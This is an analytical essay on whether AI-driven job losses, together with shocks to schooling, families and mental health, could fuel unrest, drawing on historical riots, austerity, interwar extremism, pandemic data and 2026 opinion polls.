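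Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes where they found machines and 13.6 per cent of the others. That gap alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who bought machines may have treated labourers worse in other ways, or farmers may have avoided machines where they already feared trouble.

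Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether threshing machines caused unrest. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so machines were more common where the soil was lighter. There is no obvious reason why lighter soil should have angered labourers in any other way. Parishes with lighter soil had no more unrest than others before 1830 but far more during the Swing riots, so the machines were very probably a cause.

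The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil comparison implies about 6.5 extra riots for each machine, while the simple comparison implies about 0.4. Missing records may explain much of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one. If only one in nine machines was recorded everywhere, the 6.5 extra riots would be spread across nine machines, or about 0.7 per machine.

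Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth regard these two results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. In an LSE blog post, they suggest that modern societies consider welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing technology down.

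Threshing work disappeared unusually suddenly, and the losses were concentrated. A whole village lost the same winter income to a machine in the barn of a farmer they knew, and the machine created no skilled jobs. Office workers are more spread out and have more savings than the threshers did. But in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, displaced office workers find it about four times harder than now to move into another type of work, which would make their position more like that of labourers in remote parishes.

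### Slumps and budget cuts

A government's response to a slump may affect unrest more than the slump itself. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. The average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3 per cent of national income, and about four when it cut by 5 per cent or more. Tax rises had little effect on unrest.

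The two economists also estimated how cuts and slumps combine in a country of ten million people. If the economy shrinks by 2 per cent, deepening the cuts from 1 to 10 per cent of national income raises the expected number of incidents from 0.1 to 1 a year. If the cuts stay at 1 per cent but the economy shrinks by 10 per cent, the number rises only to 0.27.

Governments often cut spending because the economy is in trouble, and that trouble could itself cause unrest. Ponticelli and Voth therefore looked at cuts that a country's neighbours had made earlier, since governments tend to copy each other, and found the same pattern. But the incidents come from reports in the New York Times, and many were peaceful demonstrations of as few as a hundred people. The link appears only in democracies, where protest is safer. It is mainly with demonstrations, strikes and riots rather than assassinations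 or coups, so it is evidence about grades 1 and 2. Mass displacement would reduce income tax receipts and raise spending on benefits. If a government responded by cutting services, it could provoke more unrest than the job losses had.

### When democracies broke down

The Great Depression is the main reason to fear grade 3. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. They compared the vote share of parties that wanted to overthrow the political system in the last election before the slump with those parties' best result afterwards. On average, it rose from under 4 per cent to almost 11 per cent. In Germany it rose from about 13 per cent in 1928 to almost 60 per cent in November 1932, while extremist parties in Ireland and Norway remained small.

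The extreme right gained a lot of support from long economic declines but little from one or two bad years. It gained most in countries that had only recently become democratic, had lost the First World War, or made it easy for small parties to win seats in parliament. The same economists conclude on VoxEU that the danger is greatest where governments allow depressed economic conditions to persist.

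Even in Germany, the unemployed were not the Nazis' main supporters. *Climate of Hate*, a study of the far right in Germany, cites research that links unemployment to extremist voting in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930. Gary King and colleagues found in 2008 that unemployed Germans turned mostly to the Communists. The largest swings to the Nazis came from people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who grew poorer in the slump but were unlikely to become unemployed. Counting only displaced workers could therefore miss many of the people whose politics would change after an economic shock.

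The Depression also shows that a democracy can survive enormous job losses. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country elected Franklin Roosevelt and kept its constitution.

Jack Goldstone and colleagues looked for more general warning signs in a 2010 study for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. They compared countries shortly before a civil war, mass killing or collapse of democracy with similar countries that stayed stable, using cases from 1955 to 2003. Their model used only four factors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. It distinguished the two groups two years ahead with over 80 per cent accuracy.

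Regime type mattered most, and the greatest danger was in partial democracies split into factions that each sought to run the state for their own side. Economic conditions added little to the model's predictions once it accounted for institutions, which suggests that the same loss of jobs would be far more dangerous in some countries than in others. But even an accurate model gives many false alarms when breakdowns are rare. If three of the world's 160 larger countries were about to become unstable, a model that was right 80 per cent of the time would probably flag two or three of them, along with about 31 that would stay stable.

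National income also affects whether democracies survive. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when income per person was $6,055 (roughly $18,000 in today's money). Between 1950 and 1990, democracies above this level lasted a combined 736 years and none fell, while 39 of the 69 poorer democracies did. They thought that wealth did little to create democracies but protected existing ones, perhaps because people who live well have too much to lose in a fight for power.

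### Do the old patterns still apply?

A run of 736 years without a collapse doesn't rule out rare ones. When something has never happened in *n* trials, a standard rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, which here is 0.4 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over a decade for each country. Some cases since 1990 also fit the pattern poorly. Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when the country was probably just above the old threshold. Hungary was well above it in 2020, when the V-Dem Institute in Sweden stopped classing the country as a democracy. Its elected government had spent ten years weakening the courts and the press. A rich country may therefore be more likely to lose its democracy gradually, under a party that angry voters elect, than through an uprising.

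Middle-income countries have less protection than rich ones. India and the Philippines earn much of their foreign income from call centres and office work for Western companies, and both are still below Przeworski and Limongi's income threshold. They also have less money for unemployment benefits. Job losses that would change an election in Canada could cause a crisis in India or the Philippines, particularly if the main parties already treated politics as a contest for control of the state.

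Most AI forecasts put unemployment within the range that countries have already experienced. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly 12 per cent of American workers are unemployed in 2030, less than half the Spanish rate in 2013. But unemployed Spaniards could expect their occupations to recover, and people displaced by AI could not if it kept taking over more work. The interwar elections suggest that a long decline is what radicalises voters.

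In the same scenario, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, so the government could have far more to spend than governments had in the 1930s. Few countries have had both high unemployment and such fast growth, and those that have, such as Bosnia after its war or Guyana during its recent oil boom, are a poor guide to a large, rich economy. Przeworski and Limongi's threshold also uses average income. A country in which AI made a few owners very rich and most people poorer would appear safer by that measure, even though most of its citizens would have less to lose. The historical patterns are therefore more reliable for a moderate shock than for the severe one that people fear most.

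### Does AI create the conditions for violence?

The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that terrorism researchers have concentrated on how violent people might use AI and neglected the grievances about AI that might lead people to violence. He describes three sources of grievance: AI can take people's work and enrich a few companies, strengthen the state's power to watch and kill, and damage communities and personal relationships.

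Veilleux-Lepage thinks two features of AI make these grievances more dangerous. One is an "accountability gap". When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit or makes their job unnecessary, nobody in particular seems to have made the decision. He expects victims to turn their anger on targets they can identify, such as executives, data centres or the councillors who approved them. The other is the "tempo problem", in which AI changes society faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can respond. People with a real complaint then conclude that they have no legal way to pursue it. He told The National (2026) that the prospect of unemployment and the way technology executives talk leave some people feeling that violence is their only recourse.

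Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone, but argues that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence, not sufficient. He presents his article as a theory that he has not tested on data. Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*, uses the argument to support a prediction of social upheaval, which goes well beyond what Veilleux-Lepage claims. The two April 2026 attacks that open Veilleux-Lepage's article also seem to have arisen from fear of human extinction and opposition to a data centre, rather than from lost jobs.

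The accountability gap could also reduce violence. Veilleux-Lepage notes that people are more likely to act on their discontent when they have someone to blame. The labourers of 1830 knew which farmers had the machines, but a graduate who can't find a job may not know that AI is the reason. His argument therefore depends on people turning their anger on substitute targets, and he supports this claim mostly with historical analogies.

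Many countries have had very high unemployment without a revolt. Finland's rate rose from about 3 per cent in 1990 to about 17 per cent in 1994, and the country remained peaceful. In 2013 more than a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in both Spain and Greece. Spain had large and mostly peaceful protests. Greece, which made some of Europe's deepest budget cuts, had serious riots, and three people died in May 2010 when rioters firebombed a bank in Athens. But both countries continued to change governments through elections.

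Unemployment can also make people withdraw from politics. After the only large factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929–30, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before and became less active in political organisations. Small Wars Journal's *The Grievance Economy* (2026) warns that AI job losses will radicalise people, but its main example is China's "lying flat" movement, in which young people gave up on careers as youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in 2023. That example is better evidence that unemployment leads to resignation than that it leads to revolt, although China represses protest and young people in a democracy might react differently.

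High unemployment on its own is therefore a poor predictor of riots. Veilleux-Lepage's theory is more plausible as an explanation for attacks by a few individuals, which don't require a mass movement and can happen even when most unemployed people have lost interest in politics.

### Are displaced graduates more likely to organise?

*When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, an opinion article in HSToday, calls a jobless graduate "a counterterrorism problem" because millions may soon be in the same position. Littlejohn also considers thwarted graduates the group most likely to cause instability. The best-known theory behind this fear is "elite overproduction", from Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. Turchin argues that when a society trains more people for positions of power and prestige than it has positions, some of those left out turn against the system and lead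 other discontented people.

In Turchin's theory, AI would contribute to unrest by reducing the number of elite jobs. If 120 people compete for 100 of these jobs, 20 are disappointed. If AI cuts the number of jobs to 80, 40 are disappointed, so losing a fifth of the jobs doubles the number of frustrated candidates. Turchin doesn't think this alone is enough to cause a crisis. His index of political stress multiplies elite competition by popular hardship and by the weakness of the state's finances, so it stays low if any of the three is close to zero.

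Turchin's own forecast is part of the evidence for the theory. In 2010 he predicted that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, and protests and riots became more common in many of these countries. Other research also fits the theory. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found that people who earned less than expected for their education were more likely to protest, and that Arab countries had expanded schooling much faster than suitable jobs before the uprisings of 2011. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found far more engineers among Islamist militants than chance would explain, especially in countries where engineers had poor job prospects.

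There is also substantial evidence against Turchin's theory. A forecast of more instability over ten years can easily come true, and the financial crisis and the pandemic could explain much of the instability that occurred. If America had simply produced too many graduates, their pay advantage over other workers should have collapsed, but it grew sharply from 1980 to 2000 and has remained high. Turchin can reply that he means people who seek power, such as ambitious lawyers, rather than everyone with a degree. That makes the theory harder to test, because researchers must decide who counts as a would-be member of the elite.

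Graduates have advantages as organisers. They take part in politics more than other people and tend to live in large cities, close to parliaments and the press. They may also feel a loss of status more strongly. Veilleux-Lepage cites research in which a perceived fall in social standing predicted support for the radical right better than material circumstances did. In Spain, young and often well-educated protesters filled city squares in 2011. Three years later a group of academics founded Podemos, a left-wing party that won about a fifth of the vote in 2015 and joined the government in 2020. This response to a lack of jobs was effective and stayed within grade 1.

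Factory workers had a different advantage, because they worked together and could stop production. American dockworkers still have that power. According to Small Wars Journal, 45,000 of them won a contract in January 2025 that requires union approval before ports buy automated equipment. People who were never hired cannot strike and have no workplace to meet in. Displaced factory workers are losing this advantage too. Anelli and other researchers found that union membership fell in the western European regions most exposed to robots, because employment moved to industries with fewer union members.

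Graduates are probably more likely than displaced factory workers to start parties and lead protests, but no more likely to riot, and they have less economic power. They may threaten a government most when other workers join them. Tunisia had an association of unemployed graduates for several years before its revolution. Early reports wrongly described Mohamed Bouazizi, the street vendor whose suicide set off the revolt in December 2010, as a graduate. President Ben Ali fled a month later, after branches of the national trade union federation called strikes across the country.

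## Would the four shocks make one another worse?

Historical evidence on unrest mostly concerns one shock at a time, usually job loss. The claim about AI is that four shocks would arrive together and do more damage together than apart. Evidence that they would arrive together would not show that they would make one another worse, or vice versa.

Some shocks merely coincide, as when a flu epidemic and a dock strike happen in the same month. Others have a common cause, as when the 1906 San Francisco earthquake broke gas pipes and water mains at once. Shocks compound when they make each other worse. In San Francisco, escaping gas fed fires that firefighters had too little water to put out, and the fires destroyed far more of the city than the shaking had.

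Shocks with a common cause are more likely to happen at once. If they also make one another worse, they would do more damage, and smaller shocks would be enough to exceed what a country can absorb.

### Does the word "polycrisis" help?

The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in the 1990s for problems that make one another worse, and the historian Adam Tooze later popularised the word. *Understanding polycrisis*, a review by Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), starts from a definition by the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The institute defines a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects.

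The institute's researchers separate stresses, which weaken a system over years, from triggers, which tip it into crisis within weeks or less. Two systems may enter crisis together because they share a stress. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) lists the spread of AI as one of fourteen such stresses, which makes it a common cause in the researchers' scheme. But the paper's summary of AI's effects mentions only one of the four shocks, job displacement, along with cybersecurity threats, misinformation, demand for resources and arms races.

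The economist Noah Smith doubts that the idea adds much. On his blog, Noahpinion, he argues that people easily see connections between alarming news stories even when those connections are weak or don't exist. For example, one of Tooze's diagrams has an arrow from oil prices to the climate crisis, but Smith thinks expensive oil helps with climate change. Smith also points to "buffer mechanisms" that dampen shocks. Consumers buy less when prices rise, central banks respond to inflation, and voters turn against leaders who go too far. Sometimes the response to one crisis even helps with others, which he calls a "polysolution". The New Deal, for example, fought the Depression and gave the United States a lasting system of social insurance.

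*Why do we need social singularity?* similarly objects that in gradual theories of AI catastrophe, feedback between the economy, culture and the state only makes matters worse, as if nobody would notice and resist. The same objection applies to the combined claim about the four shocks. Job losses could turn the public against AI and slow its spread, as they do in Barak's scenario, which would reduce the other shocks.

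Smith's criticism is fair when applied to diagrams full of arrows, but economists and psychologists have measured some of the effects these four shocks have on one another, and their results are more useful than the word.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose that each of the four shocks has a 20 per cent chance of being severe. If they are independent, the chance that all four are severe is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Now suppose that there is a 25 per cent chance of very fast AI progress, and that each shock has a 65 per cent chance of being severe if it happens and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each shock still has a 20 per cent chance overall (0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05), but the chance that all four are severe rises to 0.25 × 0.65⁴ + 0.75 × 0.05⁴, or about 4.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

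| Severe shocks | Independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 61% |
| At least two | 18% | 23% |
| At least three | 2.7% | 14% |
| All four | 0.16% | 4.5% |

With a common cause, all four shocks are 28 times as likely to happen together, but the chance of at least two rises only from 18 to 23 per cent, and the chance of none rises by half. The average number of shocks is the same in both columns. A common cause therefore matters a great deal if it takes all four shocks to destabilise a country, and much less if two are enough.

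The example assumes that fast progress raises the chance of every shock equally. This is doubtful because the harms to children and lonely adults depend less on fast progress than large job losses do. If fast progress affected only jobs and schooling, and the other two shocks each had a 20 per cent chance whatever happened, the chance of all four would fall to 0.43 per cent. It would be lower still if better models made chatbots safer.

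### From job loss to mental illness

The best-measured link is the effect of unemployment on mental health. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies of people at a single point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. Poor mental health also makes people slightly more likely to lose a job, but the follow-up studies and natural experiments indicate that unemployment itself causes distress. The effect was stronger among men and blue-collar workers, and in countries with weak protection for the unemployed.

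In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American unemployment rises from about 4 to 12 per cent. If unemployment caused the whole 18-point gap, about 2.4 million more Americans would have psychological problems (0.08 × 0.18 × 170 million). At the strict rate Scott Alexander estimated from his readers, AI psychosis would affect fewer than 3,000 American adults a year. Psychosis is much more serious than most of the problems Paul and Moser counted, but a severe employment shock would probably still put far more pressure on mental health services than AI psychosis would.

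The figure of 2.4 million may be too high, because AI threatens white-collar workers, who were less distressed by unemployment than other workers. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, also found smaller effects in 29 studies that followed people in richer countries over time. Unemployed people's mental health was about 0.2 standard deviations worse, compared with 0.5 in Paul and Moser's broader set of studies. But the gap in wellbeing was at least half a standard deviation among people who had been unemployed for more than a year or two. Office workers would be unemployed that long if AI kept taking over the jobs they were looking for.

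Gedikli and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of a loop, in which unemployment lowers wellbeing and low wellbeing makes later unemployment more likely. The correlations over time are weak, at about 0.11 from unemployment to wellbeing and 0.13 in the other direction. Even if both were entirely causal, a shock that passed from work to wellbeing and back would return at about 1.4 per cent of its original size (0.11 × 0.13). On average, then, the loop dies out rather than spiralling, although it may be much stronger for some people.

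### Deaths, and why mass layoffs are worse

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, studied Pennsylvania men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They compared men who then left firms that had shrunk by at least 30 per cent with similar men who had not lost jobs in this way. Death rates among the displaced men were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the following year and still 10 to 15 per cent higher after two decades. If that increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose between a year and a year and a half of life. Only two or three in 1,000 American men of that age die in an ordinary year, so even a doubling means two or three extra deaths per 1,000 displaced men.

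Firms might have chosen to lay off their least healthy workers, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting the men who stayed as well as those who left. The results were consistent with their main finding. But the laid-off men had lost long-held jobs in a severe regional slump, and their earnings remained 15 to 20 per cent lower in the long run. Most of the Americans whom AI may have affected so far are young people who were never hired, so the Pennsylvania figures don't apply directly to them.

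Studies from other countries disagree about how much, or whether, job loss raises the risk of death. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) found that in Brazil it raised men's risk by 23 per cent and did not affect women's. Finnish research cited by Sullivan and von Wachter found no increase. Total deaths tend to fall in recessions, perhaps because most people keep their jobs and have more time to look after themselves.

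The harm from job loss can spread within a household. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, found 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 men displaced from their jobs, with 40 per cent of those deaths among the men's spouses. Women's job losses had no such effect.

Some of the clearest evidence of compounding concerns job losses themselves. Swedish employers generally have to lay off their newest staff first, and *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) compares workers just above and just below the cut-off, who are much alike. Workers who lost their jobs in small layoffs eventually recovered their earnings in full, while those in mass layoffs suffered permanent losses. A thousand job losses at once therefore seem to do more harm than a thousand spread over several years. The damage may be milder than studies of factory closures suggest if firms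 go on shrinking by leaving posts empty, but it would be worse if they postpone the cuts until a recession.

Unemployment benefits can weaken the link between layoffs and suicide. *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality* (Hill, Regmi and Swensen, 2026) compared American counties before and after mass layoffs between 1995 and 2010. Suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose sharply in the following quarter, but the rise was more than 25% smaller where the maximum unemployment benefit was about $100 a week higher. Drug overdose deaths did not change after layoffs, whether benefits were high or low.

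### What happens to the children

Children tend to do somewhat worse at school after a parent loses a job. Ann Huff Stevens and Jessamyn Schaller found that American children became about 15 per cent more likely to repeat a school year, a rise of 0.8 percentage points. In Canada, Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that the sons of men who lost their jobs earned about 9 per cent less as adults than the sons of similar men who kept theirs. But Nathaniel Hilger, who followed the children of millions of American fathers, found that a father's layoff lowered college enrolment only slightly.

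Researchers find larger effects when they study whole communities. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and colleagues found in *Children Left Behind* that when an American state lost jobs equal to 1 per cent of its working-age population, the maths scores of 13- to 14-year-olds fell by 0.076 standard deviations. That was three to four times the drop expected from comparing children of displaced parents with other children. Pupils whose own parents kept their jobs must have suffered too, so counting only the children of displaced parents would miss most of the damage.

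The same group later used data from all 50 states between 1995 and 2011 to compare job losses while children were 12 to 17 with college attendance at 19, according to Pacific Standard's *How High Unemployment Harms the Next Generation*. Duke University's *College Attendance Drops After Widespread Job Loss* (2017) reports that after a state lost 7 per cent of its jobs, attendance among its poorest young people fell by 20 per cent, even where financial aid had increased. Ananat and colleagues attribute this to worse mental health and lower marks as well as a lack of money. Suicides and suicide attempts among African-American adolescents rose by more than two percentage points.

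Job losses can worsen adolescents' mental health and, in turn, their education, even if the adolescents never use a chatbot. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, office and professional employment falls by the equivalent of about 2.4 per cent of all jobs. If college attendance falls in proportion to job losses, it would drop by about 7 per cent among the poorest. This estimate is rough because the job losses in the American data often came from closing factories and mines, and the areas that lose office jobs to AI may be richer.

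Recessions can also send people into education, since they give up less by studying when jobs are scarce. American college enrolment grew from about 18 million in 2007 to 21 million in 2010. Total enrolment can rise even while the poorest students drop out, so an employment shock is more likely to widen the gap in college attendance between rich and poor than to reduce attendance across the board.

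### Students are already avoiding computer science

Fear of displacement can change education before many workers are displaced. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, the programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students seem to have chosen other subjects rather than given up on university.

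Journalists blame the fall in computing enrolment on AI and the shortage of entry-level coding jobs. AI may not be the only cause, since technology firms had also been cutting staff they hired in the pandemic. Visa restrictions may explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrolment, because those programmes rely heavily on foreign students. A similar drop followed the dot-com crash, when the share of new American students who planned to major in computer science fell by more than 60 per cent between 2000 and 2004.

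If junior programming work is disappearing, students who choose nursing instead are making a normal adjustment, and there will be fewer disappointed programmers in 2030. That adjustment would be one of Smith's buffers. If the fear is exaggerated, employers will be short of programmers. The economist Richard Freeman described this problem among American engineers in the 1970s. Students responded to the current job market but graduated into a different one, so shortages and gluts alternated. AI makes the choice harder, since a student who gives up programming for marketing may be no safer.

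### Could AI's benefits offset the damage?

AI that takes a parent's job could also tutor the child. In the experiments on AI and learning, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to offset the fall in maths scores from job losses of about 2.5 per cent (0.19/0.076). Families that can no longer pay for private lessons would benefit most. But most of the experiments were short and often supervised, and records of ordinary maths homework suggest that students learn less with AI. A stressed teenager whose parents are preoccupied is probably more likely to use a chatbot to finish homework quickly than to use it as a tutor.

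Therapy chatbots could similarly help people who lose their health insurance along with their job, since the trials found that supervised products relieve depression and anxiety. But the people who most need help might instead use a general chatbot, with nobody checking what it tells them. Unemployment could plausibly also make people depend more on AI companions, because unemployed people lose daily contact with colleagues and lonely people use companions more, but this is still a guess.

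Parents who lose their jobs also have more time for their children, though that doesn't always help. When Norwegian workplaces closed, Mari Rege and colleagues found that children's marks fell if their fathers worked there but rose if their mothers did. One explanation is that mothers gave the extra time to their children, while fathers who saw themselves as breadwinners brought their stress home. The fall appeared only in areas with weak job markets, which again suggests that losing a job does more harm when many people nearby are losing theirs. Parents who kept their jobs and pay but worked shorter hours because of AI would be in a much better position.

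These benefits are most likely to reach people who are already coping. They could make a moderate shock easier to bear, but households need enough money and calm to use AI well, and a severe employment shock would take away both.

### The pandemic hit everything at once

Covid-19 is the closest thing to a test of the four shocks' combined effect. Within weeks it disrupted work, schools, family life and mental health in almost every country. The table gives official American figures.

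| | During the pandemic | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Unemployment rose from under 4% to almost 15% between February and April 2020 | Under 4% again by December 2021 |
| Schooling | Maths scores of 13- to 14-year-olds fell by 8 points between 2019 and 2022 | No improvement by 2024 |
| Families | Child poverty fell from 12.6% in 2019 to 5.2% in 2021 | 12.4% in 2022 |
| Mental health | Suicides fell by 3% in 2020, but emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts by girls aged 12 to 17 were 51% higher in early 2021 than in early 2019 | More suicides in 2021 than in 2019 |

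Child poverty fell during the worst job losses since the Second World War because the government sent families money. Congress approved about $5 trillion in relief, including an extra $600 a week for the unemployed in the first months. Child poverty returned to roughly its old level once the support ended. Schooling got worse and stayed worse, since money could not replace the missed lessons.

The support also seems to have protected people's health. Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot (2024), in *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion*, surveyed 15,219 people who worked, or had recently worked, at 136 of the largest American retail and food companies. Losing a job harmed people's health and wellbeing, even when the whole workplace had closed. But people who received unemployment insurance when it was most generous, or whose benefits fully replaced their wages, fared no worse on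 either measure than those still at work. This may be partly because working in a shop in 2020 was stressful and dangerous.

That result counts against a common argument about AI. Psychiatric Times' *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (2026) argues that income support cannot protect mental health, because work also gives people structure, company and a sense of purpose. In 2020, income did much to protect mental health. But most of these workers had been out of work for months rather than years, and people in insecure service jobs may lose less of their identity with the job than an architect would.

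It is harder to tell whether the pandemic's shocks compounded. When it began, researchers were already sending daily surveys to hourly service workers in Philadelphia who had young children. Parents' and children's mental health then worsened, and it was worse in families with more hardships, such as lost work, lost income, illness and children at home. We would expect this pattern if the hardships compounded, but also if they simply added up. To show compounding, researchers would need to find that losing a job and a school place together hurts a family more than the sum of the two separate effects.

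### Did the pandemic cause unrest?

Counts of unrest in 2020 differ because they measure different things. Early on, demonstrations fell in 88 countries and rose in 52, according to *A Great and Sudden Change* by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protest around the world. Over the whole year, ACLED (2021) found more demonstrations than in 2019 but less political violence, though violence rose in nearly half of all countries. The Global Peace Index recorded a 10 per cent rise in civil unrest (SBS News, *Coronavirus had a 'significant impact' on global levels of conflict and violence*). In an article republished by The Financial Express, researchers at the International Monetary Fund, who count only major episodes, reported that the number fell to its lowest level in years.

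In the United States, between 15 and 26 million people joined protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Most protests were peaceful, but some cities had serious riots. Lawrence and colleagues treat Floyd's murder as the trigger and racism as the much older grievance behind the protests. The pandemic may have added to the anger and given people time to march, but no one can say how large the protests would have been without it. In January 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol. The country reached grade 2 but still changed governments on schedule.

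Lockdowns make the pandemic a weak test of whether four shocks cause unrest. Barrett and Chen (2021), in *Social Repercussions of Pandemics*, studied 130 countries and found that unrest becomes less likely just after an epidemic, but not after other disasters. They attribute this largely to limits on social contact. AI would impose no such limits. Unrest can also come later. Cholera killed 20,000 of Paris's 650,000 people in 1832, mostly among the poor, and contributed to an uprising the same year (Barrett, Chen and Li, 2021, *COVID's Long Shadow*). Any delayed unrest from the pandemic would also be hard to separate from unrest over AI.

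Covid-19 differed from an AI shock in other ways. It killed millions of people, which AI in ordinary use would not. Everyone could see that the virus was a threat and had reason to cooperate against it, whereas AI makes some people richer and puts others out of work. Governments had closed the schools and shops themselves, so they knew when the shock began and could reopen them.

Above all, people expected their jobs to come back. Schneider and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which workers who lost their jobs in the first weeks of the pandemic were less distressed than those who kept them. Some called it a forced vacation. This difference had faded by May 2020. In Britain and Sweden, furloughed workers showed no harm to their mental health, but people who had lost their jobs permanently did.

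## Is AI already unsettling politics?

The political reaction to AI has begun before the mass job losses many people fear. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, towns are turning away data centres, and two attacks in April 2026 appear to have been acts of opposition to AI. But far more people worry about AI than vote or campaign over it, and much of the organised opposition has little to do with jobs, education, children or mental health.

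### What people worry about

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control.

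More Americans are negative than positive about AI however surveys word the question, although the wording changes the numbers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected people. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. In a later Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent were "very" concerned, and questions that name a danger tend to draw worried answers.

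Much of the concern about AI dates from 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent again in June 2026. The shift came within about a year of ChatGPT's release, when very few people could have lost their jobs to AI. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good has risen more recently, from 31 per cent in 2025 to nearly four in ten in 2026, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by the news site Semafor. Among those aged 18 to 29, it was nearly half in 2026.

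Job loss is probably the shock that worries people most, though not by much. Nearly eight in ten people in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6 per cent expected it to increase the number. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) finds that concern about jobs is part of young people's growing unease. Park's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* also reports sharp rises in the shares of Americans who expect AI to harm schools and the environment.

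Pollsters ask about AI's effects on relationships more often than its effects on mental illness. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Two-thirds worried that people would give up relationships for AI companions, and 61 per cent worried about the energy AI uses.

Opinion of AI varies a good deal between countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that 35 per cent of Americans consider AI's present effect on society negative and 10 per cent positive, while most consider it mixed. The firm's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Similarly, Gallup has found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans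 Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

People can be excited about AI and still fear for jobs. Across 37 countries, more people expect AI to cause job losses than growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Some of the more hopeful countries are middle-income, where large job losses would do the most political damage, so public opinion there could change abruptly if the losses came.

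### Does worry change votes?

People can dislike AI and still choose a candidate because of food prices or abortion. Suppose that 64 per cent of voters think AI is moving too fast, and the issue decides the vote of one in twenty of them, or 3.2 per cent of all voters. If three-quarters of these voters chose the same party, its lead would grow by 1.6 points, enough to decide a close election.

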